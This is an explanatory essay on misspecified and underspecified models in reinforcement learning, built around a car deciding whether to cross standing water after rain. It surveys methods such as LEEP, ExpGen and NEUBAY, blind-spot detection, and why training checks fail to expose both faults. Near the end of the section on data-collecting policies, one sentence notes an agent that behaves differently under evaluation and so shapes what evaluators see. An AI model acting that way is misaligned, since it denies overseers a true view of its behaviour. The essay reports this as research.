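No policy can do better. Repeating a failed guess is always a waste, so the best policy tries each category at most once. It also guesses from most to least likely, because swapping two neighbouring guesses that are out of order always reduces the average number of guesses. If the agent guessed "dress" before "coat", putting "coat" first would save a guess 30% of the time and add one 10% of the time. In ordinary image classification, the agent gets only one guess, so it can pick the most likely answer without planning what to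 try next if it's wrong.

The agent needs memory to eliminate categories, because the picture looks the same after every wrong guess. Only the agent's history provides evidence about which environment it is in. Without memory, its best strategy is to randomise, choosing each category with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In this example, it would guess "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%, and make about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

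Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal in nearly all the possible environments can still do worse on average than acting at random. Suppose an action earns 1 in 99% of the environments and loses 100 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal with 99% probability, but loses 0.01 per step on average. Choosing at random between that action and doing nothing loses half as much.

Sometimes the best action is not optimal in any of the possible environments. Imagine two equally likely environments and two risky actions, each of which earns 1 in one environment and loses 2 in the other. An agent without memory should take neither, although one of them is certainly the right choice. (An agent with memory could try one and learn from the result, if it had enough steps left to make up for a loss.)

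Adding some randomness everywhere, a common way to keep a policy from becoming too rigid, is not enough either. In another of their examples, the agent walks down a branching tree, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. The best policy without memory picks a side at random at the top and then sticks to it, which reaches the goal half the time. If the agent instead chooses at random at each of ten levels, its chance of reaching the goal is 1 in 1,024.

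### LEEP and what followed

A posterior over entire environments is usually impossible to compute, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It draws several random samples, with replacement, from the training levels and treats each sample as an environment the agent might be in. It trains a separate policy on each sample, with a penalty for differing from the group. It then combines the policies by giving each action the highest probability any of them assigns to it and scaling the results to add up to 1. An action therefore stays available even if only one policy gives it a high probability.

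Procgen is a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, where an agent trains on 200 levels and then plays new ones. With four policies, LEEP clearly beat PPO, a standard algorithm, in three of the four Procgen games tested and matched it in the fourth. With the number of training mazes cut to 50, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than a random policy's, but LEEP avoided this.

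Later results across all 16 games were much less favourable. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, found that LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and lower in 13, though some of the gaps were small. In BossFight it scored 0.5, against 7.4 for PPO. LEEP scored only 0.3 on the BossFight levels it had trained on, so the problem was a failure to learn the game, not poor generalisation. LEEP splits its experience among several policies, which may be part of the reason.

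LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can act randomly when they disagree but can't rule out what they have already tried. Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random actions with deliberate exploration. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains ten policies to earn reward and one more to visit as many different states as possible. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a state where enough of them agree.

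ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. It worked because exploration carried over to new levels far better than reward-seeking did. With 200 training mazes, the gap between training and test scores was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a policy trained on reward. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that exploring during training also improves Procgen scores, provided that the agent seeks out situations that are uncertain because it has little experience of them, not because they are noisy.

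Memory alone did not solve the problem. Zisselman and colleagues gave an agent memory and trained it on 128 mazes with invisible walls and an invisible goal. It reached 85% success on these mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. An agent can use its memory to recognise which training maze it is in, which does not help in a maze it has never seen.

*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the idea to the way language models reason. In its toy problem, the prompt indicates a symbol that the agent must produce three times in a row. The symbol is always 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the two training answers and failed the test. An agent trained to weigh several candidate solutions, and to switch when one failed, did better in both training and testing.

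Exploration is reasonable in a maze but can be dangerous on a road. Suppose the car will meet standing water after heavy rain another 1,000 times and can learn from each crossing. It could drive through until it hits deep water, then reroute from then on. If model A is right, it will earn 1,000. If model B is right, it will get through 49 times on average before hitting deep water, for an average total of −51. This plan has a higher expected return than always rerouting unless B's probability is above about 95%. The threshold of 0.495 applies only to a car that can't use what it learns. An agent that maximises expected return might therefore well drive into the water even when it gives model B a 90% probability, because it can use what it learns in so many later encounters. Zisselman and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest limiting exploration where a wrong action could be disastrous.

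### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) extended the epistemic POMDP to offline learning, where gaps in the dataset leave several environments possible. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) also uses the epistemic POMDP to describe an agent that plans with learned models at test time.

Offline learning methods are usually conservative, so the agent avoids actions that are missing from its data or plans for the worst environment that fits the data. A conservative car would reroute after heavy rain even if model B was very unlikely. If model A were true, the car would then earn 0.5 per encounter instead of 1.

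Ni and colleagues compared the two approaches on their slot machines. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the conservative agent always played the machine it knew. The Bayesian agent, which maximised its average reward over the possible models, tried the unknown machine and then settled on the better of the two. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the conservative agent when the unknown machine was bad, and much better when that machine was good.

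On harder tasks the advantage was less clear. Ni and colleagues tested their Bayesian method, NEUBAY, on 33 datasets, mostly of simulated robots that had to walk, run or handle objects. It set new records on seven, but its average score was below that of the best conservative method on each of the four benchmarks. NEUBAY scored 80.1 to the conservative method's 83.6 on one set of walking tasks, and 28.8 to 64.9 on a set of mazes. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality data, but on only 3 of the 15 with better but narrow data.

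It is also unclear how much of its success came from adapting at test time. Without its memory, the agent's average score on the walking tasks fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on a similar benchmark it rose slightly. But on the mazes the agent could solve at all, its average score dropped from 43.2 to 1.3. Ni and colleagues also tuned some settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, as is common. An agent with only its dataset wouldn't have those test results, which can distinguish between models that fit the dataset equally well.

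### The prior has to be right

The proposition about test returns depends on a strong assumption, which Ghosh and colleagues state: the prior must be well specified, in the sense that the true environment is drawn from it. This matters most when a model is underspecified. Two models that fit the data equally well give the data the same probability, so the data leave the odds between them where they were:

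$$\frac{P(B \mid \mathcal{D})}{P(A \mid \mathcal{D})} = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid B)}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = 1 \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}.$$

If the car's designers give model B a prior probability of 30%, that probability will still be 30% after a million crossings in light rain. The car will then drive through after heavy rain. If half of its encounters follow heavy rain, it will expect to earn about 0.70 per encounter, averaging 1 if A is right and −0.01 if B is right, weighted by their probabilities. This is the correct average over many worlds, 30% of which work as B describes, but the car operates in only one world and will earn −0.01 per encounter if B is right. The epistemic POMDP gives the best response to a given set of beliefs, and here the beliefs about whether A or B is right come entirely from the designers.

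A prior can also exclude the true environment. If every model the car considers assigns zero risk to the crossing after heavy rain, the car won't reroute, however it weights those models. Its set of possible environments is then misspecified. Approximations can cause this by accident. LEEP builds its possible environments by resampling the training levels, and resampling crossings in light rain will never produce one in deep water.

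Including more possibilities can help, but an agent can work through only so many. *Beyond Markovian* notes that the candidates must be diverse enough to cover what might happen at test time, yet limited to the most plausible ones. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents which will keep learning after training should preserve their uncertainty rather than act as if every untried action were bad. As a direction for research, they suggest taking the prior from a large world model trained on broad data about how environments behave. For the car, this would help only if the data included what heavy rain does to standing water.

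### A different meaning: the "underspecified POMDP"

Researchers who design training environments also use "underspecified" to describe a deliberate choice. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced the *underspecified POMDP*, which leaves some parameters open, such as the layout of a room or the friction of a robot arm. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, write these parameters as $\theta$. Each value of $\theta$ gives one concrete environment, and the aim is to train a single policy that does well in all of them.

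An underspecified model describes only one of the environments that fit the evidence, and its user may not know that there are others. An underspecified POMDP differs in that it describes a family of environments, and its designer knows this. Using one can even help remedy an underspecified model. For example, the car's designers could build a simulator in which the risk after heavy rain is a free parameter, and train the car under many values of it.

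They would still have to choose the range. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) explains what can go wrong when an adversary picks the hardest conditions in that range for training. If the range is too narrow, the agent is unprepared for conditions it could reasonably meet. If it is too wide, the adversary will pick impossible ones. In the paper's example, a robot has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked, and pays a penalty if it tries and fails. An adversary that can hide the bowl in the locked cabinet will teach the robot not to look for it, even if in real use the bowl is always in one of the other two. The paper's method penalises the adversary for choosing conditions in which no policy could reach a set return.

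The car's designers could make the opposite mistake. If they let the risk after heavy rain vary only between 0 and 0.5%, driving through would be the best choice in every version of the simulator, and the car would learn to do it in all weathers. On roads where the true risk is 2%, it would do no better than it did with model A.

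## Missing variables and other cases where the two are hard to tell apart

The rain-blind car ignored rain because its model had no variable for it. Now suppose the car can't sense rain, so it has no rainfall data for any model to use. It trains where heavy rain precedes 5% of its encounters with standing water, and it correctly learns that the water is deep in 0.1% of cases. Driving through earns an average of 0.899 there and rerouting earns 0, so driving through is the best policy that its sensors allow. Its owners then move it to the region where heavy rain precedes half of the encounters. The water there is deep in 1% of cases, so driving through earns an average of −0.01, slightly less than rerouting.

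Was the car's model wrong, incomplete, or right about a population that then changed? There is a reasonable case for each answer.

### Right, wrong or incomplete

The model was arguably right, because it gave the true risk given everything the car could observe. Only the weather changed. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, call such a background condition a hidden context. For example, they note that "mild weather" means something different in Siberia and in Central Africa. Someone who learned the phrase correctly in Siberia will misuse it in Central Africa.

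This defence holds only if each encounter is independent of the last. If one storm covers several encounters, then hitting deep water once means that heavy rain has fallen, and the risk at the next crossing is 2%, high enough that rerouting is better. A model that still gives 0.1% is then wrong even given only what the car has observed. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) presents a method for detecting such errors, which computes the value of a situation in two ways that depend differently on the agent's history. If the two values differ, the latest observation is not a full state. But if the rain is independent from one encounter to the next, the car's history contains no trace of it and the method has nothing to detect.

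One can argue that the model is wrong because the designers used it in two regions, and no single number can be both 0.1% and 1%. Judged on both regions, the model class is misspecified. One could reply that rain was never available as an input, so its absence shouldn't count against the model. That depends on whether the choice of inputs is part of the model class, which *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls "a difficult question". In a deterministic world, all apparent chance comes from missing inputs. Nobody can measure everything, so if the choice of inputs does count, almost every practical model would be misspecified and the term would lose most of its use.

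The argument for calling the model "incomplete" is that several accounts of the weather fit the car's record equally well. The car would find a risk of 0.1% if heavy rain preceded 5% of encounters and made the water deep 2% of the time. It would find the same risk if heavy rain preceded 10% of encounters and made the water deep 1% of the time, or if rain had no effect. Where heavy rain precedes half of the encounters, these accounts predict risks of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% respectively, and rerouting is better only under the first. A model class with a hidden variable for rain would include the true account, but the car's data could not identify it.

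Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity*, study when researchers may transfer a causal effect measured in one population to another, which they call transportability. The answer depends on knowing what differs between the populations and what stays the same. If heavy rain has the same effect on depth in both regions, and only its frequency differs, the designers can calculate the new risk:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{deep}) = \sum_{r} P(\text{deep} \mid r)\, P_{\text{new}}(r) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 1\%.$$

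Here $r$ is the kind of rain. The calculation needs a separate risk for each kind, but the car's figure of 0.1% is an average over both. The designers could not recover the two risks from that average, even with a perfect weather forecast for the new region.

All three answers can be correct because they assume different things about the car's job. A model is misspecified or underspecified only relative to the situations it must cover, the observations the agent receives and the models the agent can learn. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about chance and ignorance. Two groups that overlap when a researcher measures one feature may separate completely when the researcher adds a second. If the designers built this car only for the first region, "right about a population that changed" is the best description. If they meant to sell it everywhere,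 "wrong" is fair because they chose a model class that couldn't do that job.

### What a missing variable costs

Whether we call the fault misspecification or underspecification, *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (Huang, 2026) gives an exact formula for the loss an agent incurs by treating different situations as one. For each group of situations the agent cannot tell apart, the formula takes the loss from the best single action for the whole group and subtracts the loss if the agent could choose separately in each situation.

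For the car, let $q$ be the share of encounters that follow heavy rain. A car that could sense rain would drive through only after light rain and earn $1 - q$. Without the sensor, it earns $1 - 2.02q$ by always driving or 0 by always rerouting. The missing sensor therefore costs

$$\min(1.02q,\; 1 - q)$$

per encounter. That is 0.051 in the first region and 0.5 in the second. The cost is zero where heavy rain never falls, and highest where it precedes just under half of the encounters. Huang calls a representation adequate if this cost is zero, which requires that the situations in each group that actually occur share a best action. It follows that there is no "absolutely adequate" representation, because a change in how often situations occur can make an adequate one inadequate.

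Prediction error is a poor guide to this harm. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that when a deterministic predictor receives the same input in two cases, its error in at least one case is at least half the gap between the correct outputs. For the car, any single estimate must be off by at least one percentage point in one kind of weather. But the average error can be small if one case is rare.

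*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) divides the variance in the outcomes an agent observes into a part due to real randomness and a part due to treating different states as one. In the car's first region, treating different states as one accounts for about 2% of the variance in whether the water is deep. In the wetter region it accounts for only about 1%, even though the loss from the missing sensor is nearly ten times as large.

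### Blind spots

This problem is generally called *state aliasing*, where the agent treats two different situations as one because they look the same to it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies how to find where aliasing is dangerous. One example is a car that learned to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, a street with an ambulance looks to this car like the same street without one, so it drives on confidently when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator can't help, because the car will never encounter an ambulance there.

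The underlying structure is a many-to-one map. Each state in the simulator, $s_{\text{sim}}$, stands for many real states $s_{\text{real}}$ that differ in ways the agent can't represent. Let $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ be the policy the agent learned in the simulator, and let $A(s, a)$ be 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in real state $s$ and 1 if it isn't. A simulated state is a blind spot if

$$A\big(s_{\text{real}},\, \pi_{\text{sim}}(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1 \quad \text{for at least one } s_{\text{real}} \text{ that maps to } s_{\text{sim}}.$$

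One bad case, however rare, is enough to create a blind spot. Standing water is therefore a blind spot for the car without a rain sensor even in the first region, where driving through is its best policy. Huang's formula weights each case by its frequency, so it better reflects the average loss. The blind-spot definition is more useful when a single mistake could kill someone.

The definition also means that no number of safe observations can prove that a state is safe. Suppose an observer who can see the real state labels each of the agent's actions. One "unacceptable" label establishes a blind spot, but even a thousand "acceptable" labels don't rule one out, because the next real state that looks the same to the agent might contain an ambulance. The labels give some evidence if the observer samples real states at random. If the action were unacceptable in 1% of cases, for instance, 300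 random labels would all be "acceptable" only about 5% of the time. But if the observer samples only streets without ambulances, the labels are no evidence about streets with them.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn where its own blind spots are in two simple video games. For each game they trained an agent on one version, then moved it to an altered version that stood in for the real world.

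In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the altered version, some of the fruit on the right half of the screen is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly under it, but it can't see which fruit is bad. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and earns a small bonus for flying high. The altered version has copper pipes, where the agent loses 100 points for flying high, but it can't see what a pipe is made of.

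The observer was a program trained on the altered game with full information. A classifier then used its labels to predict which other states were blind spots. The researchers scored these predictions from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missed blind spots and false alarms. In Catcher, with a lenient observer that objected only to serious mistakes, the scores on new states depended heavily on how the observer gave its feedback:

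- 0.70 when it judged the agent's action in randomly chosen states
- 0.52 when it watched the agent play and corrected it
- 0.15 to 0.27 when it demonstrated good play

The demonstrations did badly because an expert avoids bad fruit and so rarely shows what to do near it, where the agent gets into trouble. Random sampling worked best, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues admit it is unrealistic, since people don't give feedback on randomly chosen states.

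In FlappyBird, the agent could use its map to decide when to ask the observer for the right action. With a lenient observer, an agent that never asked scored −316 and one that always asked scored about 13. An agent using a map learned from corrections asked in 14% of states and scored −125. But an agent using one of the maps learned from demonstrations asked in only 5% of states and scored −373, lower than the agent that never asked.

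The method also relies on blind spots correlating with something the agent can observe, such as the right half of the screen in Catcher. The car without a rain sensor has no such signal, so its map could mark either all standing water as a blind spot or none of it.

Errors in how researchers represent states are common outside these games. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to computer security. They judged that 17 modelled the environment incorrectly and another six had minor errors, mainly in how they represented states and transitions.

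### Enough for the task but not for safety

A model can contain everything an agent needs to do its task and still lack what it needs to avoid harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a driverless car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. Driving fast through puddles is optimal if the aim is to save time, and the car could pass every test of its ability to reach its destination.

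The fault here starts in the reward, which doesn't penalise splashing, but it can spread to the model. If the designers train a model to predict only what affects reward, as they do with value-equivalent models, nothing in training requires it to track pedestrians beside a puddle. A penalty for splashing added later would depend on a variable that the model lacks. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a feature is irrelevant to safety because it is irrelevant to reward.

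Conversely, Wang and colleagues point out that a model that tries to predict everything may use its capacity on details that are easy to predict but don't matter, such as a moving background, and have less left for hazards.

### Four combinations

Misspecification and underspecification can occur separately or together. Versions of the car that can sense rain give an example of each combination:

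| | Not underspecified | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Not misspecified | The car estimates a separate risk for light and heavy rain, and has crossed water many times after both. | The car estimates a separate risk for light and heavy rain, but has crossed water only after light rain. |
| Misspecified | The car estimates one risk for all weather, and has crossed water many times after both kinds of rain. | The car estimates one risk for paved roads and one for dirt roads, ignores rain, and has crossed water only on paved roads. |

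In the bottom right cell, crossings on dirt roads would settle the second number, but neither number could be right in all weather.

Fixing a misspecified model can leave it underspecified. Suppose engineers give the car from the ambulance example a siren detector. Its model class can now represent ambulances, but its simulator still has none, so the data don't determine what will happen if the car keeps driving when the detector goes off. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes a general form of this trade-off, in which measuring more features reduces apparent randomness but can increase the uncertainty that comes from having too little data.

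### Three diagnostic questions

The definitions suggest three questions to ask about an agent that makes mistakes:

1. Would more data of the same kind help? If so, the agent has too little data, which is a simpler problem than either fault.
2. Would data of a new kind help, with the same model class? If so, the model is probably underspecified.
3. Would a richer model class help? If so, the model is probably misspecified.

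The first two questions are easy to confuse because researchers often define ignorance as whatever more data would remove. But *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance survives any amount of data from the same source, yet can be removed by a single sample from a different source. An example is the car that has crossed water only after light rain. More such crossings can't distinguish model A from model B, but finding deep water once after heavy rain would rule out model A, in which heavy rain carries no risk. If the water after heavy rain were shallow every time, about 150 crossings would favour model A by 20 to 1.

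New data can also help a misspecified model a little, so the second question needs care. Relearning in the wetter region raises the rain-blind car's average reward from −0.01 to 0 but makes its estimate less accurate after light rain. Unlike an underspecified model, a misspecified one has to get worse in some situations to get better in others.

Researchers disagree about how to classify the errors that the third question reveals. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools. One calls the error from a poor model class irreducible, because no amount of data can remove it while the class stays the same. The other calls it reducible, because the designer could choose a better class. The second view is more useful to someone trying to fix an agent.

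Sometimes we have to ask the questions together, as with the car that has no rain sensor. More crossings in the first region would not help it. Crossings in the wetter region would give it the right average there, but that would raise its reward by only 0.01 per encounter. A richer model class alone would not help, because the data contain no record of rain. But a rain sensor, a model with a variable for rain, and crossings after both kinds of rain would together raise its reward in the wetter region to 0.5.

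### Do large neural networks make misspecification obsolete?

A large neural network can approximate almost any function of its inputs, so its model class should contain the truth or something very close to it. Using a larger network can therefore address misspecification caused by a small model, as in the example of the car that can store only one number. Barsainyan and colleagues likewise say that better feature extraction can resolve the aliasing when a game's screen contains all the relevant information. But a larger network can't remove the limits set by an agent's sensors, memory and training objective, and it can make underspecification worse because more versions of it may fit the same data.

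When a relevant variable is missing from the observations altogether, Barsainyan and colleagues write that aliasing "persists regardless of representational capacity". A robot experiment shows how much this can matter. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One world model used only a camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch did so only once. (Half of the bottles in training were empty, so a good camera-only model would probably have put the risk of a steep pour nearer to 50%. Part of the optimism may therefore be the model's own error.)

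The researchers then made both robots more cautious, until each spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. The camera-only robot now completed the harmless pour of an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the robot with touch. Its caution prevented most spills but also most of the harmless pours.

Some missing variables matter less. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and the clock in the video game Boxing, one learning program did as well as before or slightly better. When they covered much of the right half of the screen, the agents learned to keep their opponents in the visible part.

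Memory sets a second limit. Suppose the car has a rain sensor but keeps only the last ten minutes of readings, and it reaches standing water an hour after a storm. The sensor detected the rain, but the car has since discarded those readings, so a larger network can't use them. A longer memory has its own problems. Wang and colleagues note that a stored belief can go out of date when the world changes and no new observation corrects it. Knowing what to keep is also hard. The test in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* can show that an agent needs memory, but by itself it "cannot yet tell us what to remember".

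The training objective matters even when the sensors and the memory stay the same. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety program used a learned world model to decide when to take over and what to do. With only an ordinary camera, the program lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

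The researchers then trained a third model that received only ordinary images as input but had to predict both ordinary and infrared images. This model also lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't judge the temperature well, so it acted earlier than the model with infrared input and at more variable temperatures. The extra training target apparently taught it that lifting the pan prevents overheating, which the first model had failed to learn from the same kind of input.

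This repair was possible because the researchers already knew that temperature mattered. Kim and colleagues describe it as converting "unknown unknowns", relevant quantities missing from both the observations and the learned model, into "known unknowns". Classical robotics deals with known unknowns because an engineer lists the variables in advance, and the robot can track its uncertainty about the ones it can't observe. A network that learns its own variables has no such list, however large the network is.

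## Why both faults pass training checks

Before developers release an agent, they usually measure its model's prediction error on held-out data, its average return and its success in simulated trials. A car with a wrong or incomplete model of standing water can do well on all of these training checks. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A check scores records of what the agent observed and did.
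2. The records come from the training environment, under whichever policy collected the data.
3. The score is an average.

If two environments produce the same records equally often, an agent has the same chance of passing the training checks in both, even if it is safe in only one.

### Two environments with the same records

A record $h$ is a sequence of actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$. If the data-collecting policy $\pi$ acts only on what is in the record, then the probability of $h$ in an environment $M$ is

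$$P_M^\pi(h) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})\; M(o_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the part of the record before step $t$.

*Proposition.* If $P_M^\pi(h) = P_N^\pi(h)$ for every record $h$, then every check computed from the records has the same chance of passing in $M$ as in $N$.

To prove this, let $c(h)$ be the probability that the check passes when the record is $h$. The check can be the whole pipeline, from training a model on one part of the record to scoring it on the rest. The probability of passing in $M$ is $\sum_h P_M^\pi(h)\,c(h)$, and replacing $M$ with $N$ leaves every term the same.

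The two environments can still differ in what follows an action the policy never takes, because $\pi$ gives any record with that action a probability of zero. They can also differ in situations that never come up in training. An underspecified model passes training checks because the records don't distinguish between such environments. For example, if all of the car's records come from light rain, a check with a 99% pass rate in a world where heavy rain is harmless will have the same pass rate in a world where heavy rain makes the water deep in 2% of cases.

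A misspecified model can pass for the same reason. If the records leave out rainfall and encounters are independent, a world where only heavy rain is dangerous can produce the same records as one where the risk is 0.1% in all weather. No check on those records can then show whether a model that uses a single risk for all weather is exactly right or badly wrong.

As with models A and B earlier, such data don't change the designers' prior odds between the two candidates. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that this holds even in environments where the whole history matters, and they checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. One of their examples is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The planner's records include many late deliveries on the route, but they can't show whether lateness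 carries over into the next period, because the planner never uses the route then.

The problem can remain even after the agent has visited every state. In another of their examples, an agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run down a corridor. Running shows the same cue again in the first model, and left or right at random in the second. Waiting gives a random observation in both. An agent that always waits reaches both of the states that matter, "the cue was left" and "the cue was right", but never learns which model is true. If it ran once after a left cue and saw "right", it could rule out the first model.

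Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that takes two candidate models and a policy, and determines whether the policy's data could ever distinguish the models. If the policy may take more actions, the same algorithm finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish them. Its answers matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs they tried. But someone has to write down both models first, and a designer who has never thought about rain won't include it in either.

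Some checks use more than the records. Engineers who build a simulator by hand can include what they know about floods. A simulator that learned from the car's own records adds no information, because its output is a function of those records and the proposition covers it. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the value of such tests depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions of use.

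### The policy that collected the data

A large and varied enough dataset leads to the same model whichever policy collected it, but only if the agent observes the full state. *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) gives a small example in which two states look identical to the agent. Going up earns 10 in one and loses 10 in the other. A model learned from a policy that always arrives in the first state predicts a reward of 10 for going up, while one learned from a policy that always arrives in the second predicts −10. Infinite data would not make the two models agree. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

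Chaudhari and colleagues prove that each model still predicts the correct return for the policy that collected its data, which is why it passes training checks. Suppose the car's data come from the wetter region and from the cautious drivers described earlier, who cross one in four flooded roads after heavy rain. In 1,000 encounters, they cross 500 times after light rain and 125 times after heavy rain, and they hit deep water 2.5 times on average. If the records leave out rainfall, the measured risk is 2.5 in 625 crossings, or 0.4%.

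A model with this risk correctly predicts that the drivers will earn 0.37 per encounter. It also predicts that a car that always drives through would earn 1 − 101 × 0.004 = 0.596, when it would actually earn −0.01. Checking the model against the drivers' results can't reveal this error.

Chaudhari and colleagues correct for the difference between policies by giving more weight to records that the new policy would produce more often. In their tests, the uncorrected method remained biased in most environments however much data it had, while the corrected estimates improved. But the correction assumes that the data-collecting policy acted only on recorded information, and the human drivers acted on rainfall, which the records omit. Every crossing therefore gets the same extra weight, and the estimated risk stays at 0.4%.

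*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that data can fail to identify an action's effects either because nobody tried the action or because people tried it for reasons that the data omit. Collecting examples of every action fixes only the first problem. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can also create the second problem by leaving out part of what the agent observes.

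An agent's own policy can also create misleading patterns. In a deterministic maze, an agent that always takes the same route can choose its turns by a timer instead of by where it is. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the resulting shortcuts as habits that work only on the agent's usual trajectories. If the agent follows its usual policy during testing, it stays on those trajectories and the habit looks like knowledge of the maze. The problem is worse if the agent behaves differently under evaluation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the agent's policy then helps determine what the evaluators can observe, and that more data from the same kind of evaluation does not solve the problem.

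### Averages and rare events

The proposition holds for any score, averaged or not. Averaging matters when the two environments only occasionally produce different records.

Suppose a test includes 2,000 encounters with standing water, 5% of them after heavy rain, and the car drives through every time. It makes 100 crossings after heavy rain, each with a 2% chance of deep water. The chance that the test misses every deep case is

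$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%.$$

When that happens, the records are the same as if heavy rain were harmless. A check that always passes a safe car must therefore pass this one at least 13% of the time.

The average return is even less informative. In this test, a car that reroutes after heavy rain earns 0.95 per encounter, and a car that always drives through earns 0.899 on average. But the second car scores 1 if the test has no deep water, and it practically ties at 0.9495 if there is exactly one deep crossing, which happens 27% of the time. So in about 40% of such tests, the average return would give no good reason to prefer the safer car. The expected gap of 0.051 is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.07, and it would take roughly 15,000 encounters to shrink that error to half the gap.

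A developer could instead test crossings made after heavy rain separately. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 101, the point at which rerouting becomes better, the car would need to make about 303 of these crossings without hitting deep water. This follows from the "rule of three", under which the upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Since 5% of encounters come after heavy rain, collecting 303 such crossings would take about 6,000 encounters in all.

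This test is much better at catching the dangerous car, which would pass only 0.2% of the time. But it also often fails safe cars. If the true risk were 0.5%, driving through would be the right choice, yet the car would hit deep water at least once in 78% of such tests.

An average can also be high because most situations are easy. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

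### Traces of a wrong model

Unlike underspecification, misspecification can be detectable in the logs, because a misspecified model may keep making errors on the data it trained on. Suppose the logs include rainfall but the car uses the rain-blind model. That model and the correct one both predict "shallow" every time, so both are right in 99.9% of crossings. They also predict the same overall frequency of deep water.

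The difference usually shows up if the developer compares the probabilities that the two models gave to what happened. Each deep crossing after heavy rain favours the correct model by about 20 to 1 (2% against 0.1%), while each crossing that isn't deep slightly favours the wrong one. A test with 100 crossings after heavy rain would typically include two deep ones, which would make the overall odds about 60 to 1 for the correct model. But 13% of such tests would include no deep crossings, and the odds would then be about 7 to 1 for the wrong model. The developer also has to think of comparing the two models. A low average error gives no hint that a variable is missing, because nobody knows how low the error could have been.

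If the logs don't include rainfall, the only possible trace of it is in the order of events. Suppose encounters come in pairs, and one storm covers both. Two deep crossings in a row then happen once in 50,000 pairs, compared with once in a million if encounters were independent. That is 20 times as often, but a test of 1,000 pairs has only about a 2% chance of including one such pair.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* tests for this kind of dependence on history by comparing two estimates of each observation's value. The Monte Carlo estimate averages the returns that followed the observation. The one-step estimate adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which is valid only if that next observation is a full state. The lambda discrepancy is the difference between the two estimates.

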